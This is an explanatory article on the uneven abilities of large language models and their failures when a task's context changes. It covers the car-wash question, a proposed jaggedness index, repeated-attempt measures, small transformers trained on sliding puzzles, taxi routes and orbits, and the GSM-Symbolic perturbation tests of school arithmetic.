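# Uneven abilities in large language models and their sudden failures when a task's context changes

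## Jaggedness, perturbations and how both are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do some very hard things and still get easy ones wrong. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning an uneven profile of abilities whose strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Two results from the autumn of 2026 illustrate this unevenness. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later. Two months earlier,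 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading pictures of analogue clocks, got the time right on 66.7% of them. People get 89.1% right, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026).

The gap between models and people in reading clocks is closing fast, though. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, with 180 clock faces and eleven models, the best model scored 13.3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top score at 50.1%. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the top-scoring model as GPT-5.4 High. Because scores can change this quickly, any claim about what language models cannot do should include the date and the model's name. The human figure also rests on just five people.

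A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes training as a game in which the model repeatedly guesses the next word in a sentence and gets better as it is trained on more sentences. Those sentences are the training data, which for a large model include much of the public internet. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. The prompt is the text a user types in, and companies usually put their own instructions before it, hidden from the user.

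A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which lets researchers compare models by score. Scores can mislead if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, because a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This is called contamination. Scores can also mislead because some benchmark questions are invalid. Stanford HAI cites a review that found rates of invalid questions from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems.

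### Where the term comes from

The "jagged" image comes from an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some then did 18 small tasks involved in inventing a new shoe and bringing it to market. The others got a business case and used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend one of a company's brands for investment. The researchers chose the business case because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, as the decisive details were in the interviews.

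On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got better marks for their answers. Dell'Acqua gave the average gain in marks as 40% in VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*, but the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports 32%. On the business case, however, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those working alone.

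The frontier was jagged because tasks that looked about equally difficult to professionals fell on different sides of it. The scores come from people working with a 2023 model, so the 19-point loss combines GPT-4's errors with the consultants' willingness to accept them. The researchers searched for a task outside the frontier, and the one they found is enough to show that the frontier exists but gives little information about its shape.

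The phrase "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, in a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs the exchange. Karpathy wrote that he had come up with the term for the odd fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and also struggle with "some very dumb problems", such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is the bigger number. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant experiment's researchers, pointed him to the 2023 paper. Karpathy cheerfully conceded that he might have come across it. A longer copy of his post, *Jagged Intelligence*, adds nonsensical moves in tic-tac-toe and a miscount by GPT-4o, which found two r's in "barrier". (Tokens offer a partial excuse for the miscount: a model that receives a word in one or two chunks never gets its letters one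 by one.)

Those examples are from 2024, and by 2026 Karpathy had a newer one. In a talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he asked how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could reorganise a code base of a hundred thousand lines and yet advise him to walk to a car wash. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* offers an explanation based on training. AI companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easiest to compute where a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. This explanation fits the Lean proof but fits the clocks less well, since the time on a clock face drawn by a program is also easy to check. Checkable answers may help only once a company decides to build training exercises that use them.

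### Uneven across tasks, unstable on one task

Writers use "jagged" for two different claims. One, which was Karpathy's complaint, is that a model's ability varies from task to task. The other is that its ability on a single task varies when the context changes. Salesforce's blog post *Jagged Intelligence* leans towards the second when it contrasts "jaggedness", the unevenness that remains on supposedly solved problems, with accuracy on ever harder ones. Neither claim implies the other. A model could be equally bad at clock tasks in every context, or be roughly as good as people at everything and still do worse when the wording changes.

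The car-wash question illustrates both. It began on the social network Mastodon, where a user named Kevin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered "walk", as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

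*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a test of seven open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and run. Access to the weights lets researchers measure the exact probability that a model gives to each answer, which is more informative than the answer alone. Six of the seven models favoured "walk" on all six phrasings of the question, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to roughly a million to 1. GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" on all six. Because rewording the question never changed which answer the other six models favoured, their failure was a consistent weakness rather than a sign of instability.

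The same researchers also found that hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive". Changing the errand, which is the reason for taking the car, had smaller effects in no consistent direction. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that an explicit number in the question outweighs an unstated requirement.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question. When the prompt contained only a short template for structured reasoning, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials with one and in none with the other. Even the six successes look shaky, because seven responses in that condition mentioned that the car must be at the car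 wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The experiment covered one question and one model from early 2026, and a program graded the responses by matching phrases. Still, the drop from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 20 is far too large to attribute to chance.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change researchers make to a task or its surroundings to test whether a model still performs well. Perturbations differ in what they change. The car-wash question can serve as an example of most tasks here.

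| What changes | The car-wash question after the change | Is "drive" still the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | The user needs the car "cleaned" and no longer wants to "wash" it | Yes |
| Demonstrations | Three solved questions about short trips come first, all with the answer "walk" | Yes |
| Added text | Several pages of product instructions surround the question | Yes |
| Answer format | The model must reply with a single word | Yes |
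| Tools | The model can look up the route on a map service | Yes |
| Task size | The user has fifteen errands and wants a plan for the whole day | No, the answer is now a plan |
| Answerability | The user leaves out the reason for the trip | No, the model should ask, or answer that it depends |

Demonstrations are worked examples in the prompt that show a model what to do. In-context learning happens when a model picks up a task from them without any change to its weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and further tries after a failure.

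The first five rows are meaning-preserving perturbations, which leave the problem and its correct answer unchanged. They give the cleanest evidence because a different solution can't explain a model's failure. But they may still be unfair. Three examples in a row with the answer "walk" might well mislead a person too, and a one-word reply leaves a model no room to work the problem out. Comparing models with people helps here. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to a control group of 10,000 people as well as to the models.

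The last two rows need more careful interpretation. A longer task offers more chances for error, so some decline is to be expected even from a system that has mastered each step, and the steepness of the decline is more informative. A perturbation that removes the answer instead tests whether the model detects that it is missing. Researchers often call a large, abrupt fall in accuracy a collapse, but they have no common threshold, so a ten-point fall might count as a collapse in one paper and as noise in another.

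### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

For unevenness across tasks there is now a proposed measure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper from January, start from the observation that a model is jagged only by comparison with people. Each task therefore needs a human baseline. Take the model's score on the task, x, subtract the human average, μ, and divide by the human standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. The result is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person:

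z = (x − μ) / σ

Some tasks would produce absurd values. A calculator's z-score for long multiplication would be enormous, and that one task would then swamp everything else. So Morris and colleagues clip the score at a limit C, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 as −3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

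J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

An index of 0 means a perfectly smooth profile, but not necessarily a good one, since a model that was two standard deviations worse than people at everything would also get 0. The index cannot exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tasks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

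| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | Its z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

None of the four z-scores reaches the limit of 3, so clipping changes nothing. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The index fell by about 0.6, which would make the newer model smoother as well as better (the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38).

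Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method, and it doesn't support a stronger conclusion. With two tasks, the trend is just the change in the gap between one pair of benchmarks, and any other pair could have moved the other way. There is also a ceiling effect. Gemini 3 Pro had already answered 14.25 of the 15 competition questions on average, so its mathematics score could barely rise, while its puzzle score had plenty of room to improve. Under those conditions, improvement almost inevitably narrows the gap, but it could never close it, purely because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests. A model with perfect marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47.

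The choice of people for the baselines matters just as much. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, in effect the students who sat the competition, and the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. Most ordinary adults would solve few if any AIME questions, so if they were used for both baselines, both Gemini models would hit the limit of 3 in mathematics. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26, with no change in the models or their answers.

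A model's measured jaggedness also depends on how the tasks are chosen. Morris and colleagues discuss drawing them from psychologists' categories of mental ability, from practical skills such as writing and coding, or from what people use deployed models for. Morris and colleagues also compare a model on its own with people on their own, and note that tools could change the results for either.

Jaggedness is worth measuring partly because its degree might matter for safety and jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may still need people to cover its gaps, which limits how far it could carry out a complicated plan by itself. A smoother system with the same peak abilities might not need them. The economist Alex Imas suggests in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that if AI can do only some of the tasks in a job, the worker may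 have more time for the bigger ones. These are still conjectures, and testing them would take an index that covers many more than two tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The index takes one average score per task, so it is blind to instability. Two models with the same average would get the same index even if one of them failed at random and the other never wavered. To tell them apart, researchers run each task several times and count in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

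pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

If a model is right 95% of the time and makes four independent attempts, the chance that all four fail is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about six in a million. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore above 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. Pass@4 matters to a mathematician with a proof-checker, who can throw away bad attempts and needs only one good one, while the chance that all succeed matters to someone who lets a model issue refunds all day and needs every attempt to be right.

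Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for a second model that always solves 95% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other 5%. This model's average is also 95%, and so are its pass@4 and pass^4. A wide gap between pass@4 and pass^4 therefore suggests that there are tasks the model solves only some of the time, while a narrow gap with a low score suggests that there are tasks it consistently fails.

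Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test of questions about scientific images, ran each of its 161 tasks three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon (high), got 103 tasks right all three times, and GPT-6 Astra (max) got 101. Artificial Analysis found that the models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers solved them more consistently.

Nobody changed anything between those three runs. A model's answers vary somewhat even when the prompt stays the same, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If a model answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time, someone who asks it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake. To blame a failure on a change of context, one has to know how often the model fails without the change. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* handles this well by running the short template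 on its own another 100 times, and Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving every time.

Repeating a test can show that a fall in score is real, but not what caused it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ask whether models fail the elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that uses pass^k, because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. A fall after a perturbation has three possible causes. The model may have lacked the skill all along and passed the original version from memory or through a shortcut that happened to fit it. It may have the skill but not use it in the new setting, which is a gap between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a given test). Or the change may have produced a different task, so that the old score was never evidence about the new one.

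## Small models trained on a known task: a sliding puzzle, a street map and planetary orbits

These causes are hard to tell apart in a commercial chatbot, because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. Some researchers have therefore trained their own small models, each on a single task, using data they produced themselves. When a model fails, they can check whether its training data included anything like the case it failed on.

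### The easiest sliding puzzles

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid that holds fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order from 1 to 15. Bhatia built his September 2026 essay around a small transformer that he trained to solve this puzzle and nothing else. (The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, and the T in GPT.)

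Bhatia first made up a language for the puzzle, with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. A sentence begins with 16 tokens that list the starting board square by square. Each token after that names the tile that slides into the gap, and the full stop marks a solved board. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with an algorithm he called the teacher, and wrote each board and its solution as a sentence. The model learned from these sentences by predicting the next token, as a chatbot learns from English. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the tokens described a grid.

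Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. Afterwards Bhatia tested it on 3,000 random boards from outside the training data. It solved 2,998 of them, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. Memory can't explain this. There are 16! ways to fill the 16 squares, and sliding can turn only half of them into the solved board, so the number of possible puzzles is

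16! / 2 = 10,461,394,944,000

A million is about one ten-millionth of that.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one slide away from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that had no gap beside it. It also made a few moves and lost on a board that was already solved, where the right output was a full stop. The model assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

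Part of the explanation is that random boards are rarely easy. In a solved board the gap sits in a corner, so only two tiles can move, and only two boards are one slide from solved. Including the solved board, that makes three out of 10.5 trillion, and the chance that a million random boards include any of them is about one in 3.5 million. Bhatia puts the chance that a random board is within 20 moves of its solution at about one in three million, so a training set of a million probably contained none. Most random boards need at least 30 moves even with perfect play, and the model's solution to one test board took 88.

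Bhatia plotted accuracy against difficulty and found that it was close to perfect at difficulties with many training boards but fell sharply on easier ones. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Bhatia points out that people fail in the opposite way, since a child could solve the one-move board.

Rarity doesn't fully explain this, though. Every solution reaches a board one slide from solved just before its last move, so the training data held about a million examples of finishing from such a board. The model made that last move correctly in all 2,998 of its successes. But the data almost certainly had no sentence that *opened* with such a board. The model seems to have learned to continue the teacher's solutions from typical openings, rather than learning a rule that gives a good move for the current board regardless of how it arose.

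The 99.9% figure could not have revealed this, because Bhatia's test boards came from the same random process as the training boards. A tester would have to draw about 3.5 trillion random boards, on average, to find one of the three easiest.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

If narrow data caused the failure, broader data should fix it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a test, although its own question was whether a model that gives good directions has learned a map.

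The researchers took pick-up and drop-off points from public records of New York taxi rides and placed them on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sentence gave an origin, a destination, the compass directions for the journey and an end marker. They had to generate the routes themselves, and made three datasets. The first used the shortest path between the two points. The second, a "noisy" version, used the shortest path after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third used random walks through the streets. They trained separate transformers on each dataset.

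All the models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97%. The next turn a model ranked first was legal nearly 100% of the time. The researchers could identify the taxi's current intersection from a model's internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

Legal turns are weak evidence that the models had a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a board game. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two very different positions can allow the same next moves, so telling them apart requires looking more than one move ahead.

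Their tests do this using the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns deterministic finite automata. These systems have a finite number of states, and each token leads from one state to exactly one other. In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. The theorem implies that for any two different states, some series of turns, called a continuation, is valid from one and invalid from the other. Two routes that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations.

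The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map would accept the same continuations after both routes, where accepting a continuation means giving every turn in it a probability above 1%. The pair scores 0 if the test finds a continuation that the model accepts after only one of the routes, and 1 otherwise.

The distinction test takes routes to two different states. Let T be the set of continuations that are truly valid after the first route only, and M the set that the model accepts after the first route only. The researchers keep the shortest members of each set, min T and min M, which end at the first turn that separates the two routes. Then

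recall = |min T ∩ M| / |min T|  and  precision = |min M ∩ T| / |min M|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences it produces that are real. The true street map would score 1 on every test.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
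| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. For the random-walk model, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a check, they drew another map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the model's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were worse than random mistakes on top of a correct map.

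Drivers need to reroute when a road is closed. To test this ability, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one while it was generating a route. They made sure that a valid way to the destination still existed. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
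| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the 1% column, a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The shortest-path dataset averages about 41 tokens per route, or some 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of journeys would meet at least one. The share of failures rose by almost as much, 30 percentage points. The same estimate roughly fits the noisy model.

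The random-walk model handled detours far better, even when the researchers replaced its choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. With a 75% chance of these adversarial detours, it still completed 51% of its routes. It also had the most training data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the noisy model had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model and handled detours no better. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the noisy and random-walk models both had 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike the other training routes, the random walks took the taxi to places, and in directions, that no efficient route would.

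The random-walk model's robustness complicates the researchers' view that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. The model failed the compression test half the time, and the impossible streets described above came from its map. Its near-perfect distinction scores are more consistent with its robustness. A model can apparently recover from detours if it distinguishes between different places, even when it fails to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

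Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid. An earlier team had trained one model on championship games and another on artificially generated ones. The two models performed similarly on the usual tests. When Vafa and colleagues forced changes to the models' moves, the model trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, but the championship model failed at once. Good players avoid most legal positions, so records of their games contain few examples of how to play from them.

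### Orbits without gravity

Coverage explains the next failure less well. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, and his laws could also be used to answer questions unrelated to predicting positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's laws.

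The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data.

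Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive-bias probe to find out what those predictions were based on. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms will favour rules that involve mass, distance and velocity.

1. The researchers specify the state that a model with the right understanding would use. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
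2. They invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In every task the correct output is a simple function of the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means that they continue its training on the new examples.
4. They run all 100 copies on the same new orbits and measure how similar the outputs are for each pair of orbits.
5. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of similarities.

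If m_D(x) is the output for orbit x from the copy that trained on task D, the similarity of two orbits x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −(1/100) · Σ [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

with the sum running over the 100 tasks. Values near zero mean that the copies nearly always treat the two orbits alike. A model that worked from Newton's state would treat the same pairs alike as the oracle does. The transformer did not. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

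The researchers also tested gravity directly. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The team fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

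F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

Three of the five left out distance, and none contained both masses and the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the oracle, they got Newton's law every time.

It would be a mistake to read these formulas as a description of what the transformer computes.

A symbolic regression always returns some formula, and on erratic predictions it returns a strange one. But the oracle's success shows that the method can find the law when the predictions follow it. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier set-up, with only two bodies of similar mass, and the program returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

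Their experiments with Othello suggest that instead of the underlying rules, a model learns only as much about the board as it needs to predict a legal move. They fine-tuned a model on game records to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, since Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict the next position and no training example required calculating a force.

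In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied with a more specific diagnosis in *From Kepler to Newton*, beginning with how the model represents the bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which is random when training begins. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the 2025 model's embeddings and found that it had learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the embeddings had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A model that represents distance inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

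In small experiments on sine waves, they worked out how this internal map improves with D, the number of training tokens, and worsens with V, the number of bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less in the larger runs, but cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

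Liu and colleagues preferred to fix this by dropping the bins and feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute that to small errors that build up as a model predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the positions during training so that the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. The numerical version then beat the binned version at every amount of data they tried.

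The repaired model predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. To get Newton, the researchers had to shorten the model's memory. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Only the current position and the one before it appear on the right. A model that can see a thousand past positions can fit a curve through them and extend it, but one that sees only the last few has too little to fit a curve to. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the immediate past, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force.

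Their result shows that the 2025 failure was not inherent to transformers, but it doesn't show that a transformer would find Newton's laws unaided. Liu and colleagues call their changes minimal, and the changes are far more general than writing the law of gravity into the model. But they chose a short memory already knowing that applying the law requires only the recent past, which gives the model a substantial hint. Their simplified test orbits also have one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the model doesn't have to work out any masses.

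### From small models to large ones

Large models can also solve a task without having a coherent picture of it. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually judged further clues differently depending on which set it had seen. It scored only 0.21 on this test, called compression. The best score, 0.53, came from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All eight models are now at least two years old.

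Newer evidence suggests that coverage matters in large models. von Weizsäcker (2026) tested several generations of GPT models on chess positions, sorted by how close they were likely to be to the training data. The models played worse as the positions became less familiar, and on positions out of distribution their play fell to the level of random moves. Bhatia's curve shows the same gradient, although von Weizsäcker had to estimate what the training data contained. Unfamiliar chess positions may also be harder in themselves. The 15 puzzle avoids this problem because its unfamiliar boards were the easy ones.

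That reversal of easy and hard probably doesn't carry over to large language models. Bhatia's data lacked easy boards because he drew the boards at random. Large models train on textbooks and websites, which are full of simple examples, so their failures on simple questions need another explanation, such as unusual wording.

The small models also had no way to work around a gap in their training. Bhatia's model had to output a move immediately, and its vocabulary had no words for anything else. A large model can reason in writing first, or write a program. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) describes a puzzle whose solver must cover 90 numbered hexagons with a chain of paths, each adding up to 20. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote a C program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT stopped without a solution, possibly because it ran out of time on a limited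 plan. A correct search program applies the rules to any board it receives, common or not.

*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes the same approach applied to Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a warehouse. Healey worked with Anthropic's models for two weeks and wrote none of the code himself. The resulting program solves more levels than any other published solver on both standard collections, including 24 levels that no program had solved before. Healey directed the work and paid for a great deal of computing, so this doesn't test what a model does when it is simply given a puzzle. But it does show that a general model can produce a method that works across thousands of levels, while Bhatia's model failed to learn such a method even for one small grid.

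These results bear on an argument in a forum post from early 2025, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. The post lists a sliding puzzle among the reasoning tasks that models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 failed. Its author was certain that training on such tasks would fix the failures, but thought that doing so would be beside the point. If all their other training hadn't prepared the models for something so simple, the author doubted that this kind of architecture could handle any novel reasoning.

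The first half of that argument still has force. Adding one-move boards to Bhatia's training data might well fix the model's failures on those boards without revealing its next gap. But training on random walks did more than fix one gap, because it prepared the taxi model for detours that the researchers had chosen to be as unexpected as possible. The doubt about novel reasoning is harder to defend now that general models have written a Sokoban solver that completes levels no earlier program could.

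The newest models still have gaps, but of a different kind. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its November launch and wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but if it is right, a model that confidently fails a one-move puzzle is a poor guide to where Fable 5.2 is weak. It still clearly shows how a score of 99.9% can hide a gap.

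## School arithmetic problems with altered numbers and added sentences

Researchers can take a question a commercial chatbot's training data probably contained, change its details and see whether the model still answers correctly, even without access to that data. School arithmetic suits this well because each answer is a single number and a program can write as many new versions of a question as needed.

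Most of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 "grade school math" problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced the collection when even the largest models did badly on it. The problems are short stories about shopping, wages or fruit, and they need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models correctly answered about 95% of the 1,319 problems set aside for testing. Either the models had become good at school arithmetic, or their training data included the test questions, which had been freely available for three years.

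### Fifty versions of each question

To find out which, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Each template has blanks in place of the names and numbers, a list of what may fill each blank, and conditions that keep the problem sensible (for example, a total may have to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number). A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions, or 50 parallel versions of one 100-question test. The researchers checked by hand any question that fewer than two models solved.

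The team, mostly at Apple, tested 25 models, from open-weight models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt included eight solved examples and asked the model to work step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One more condition | Two more conditions | One irrelevant clause |
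|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When researchers changed the names and numbers in the questions, Phi-2's score fell by almost 12 points and GPT-4o's by a tenth of a point. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals, while changing only the numbers lowered them more. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the 50 new versions. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a model that had memorised the original questions would score lower on the new versions.

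The next two columns come from problems that really are harder. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. With one more condition, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. With two, any bill above $10 also gets a 25% discount, which makes it $18. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by almost half as the two conditions were added, while o1-preview's didn't fall at all. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the weaker models' losses grew faster than the number of conditions. But they also note that each condition may add more than one step to the solution, so it is hard to say how steep a decline to expect.

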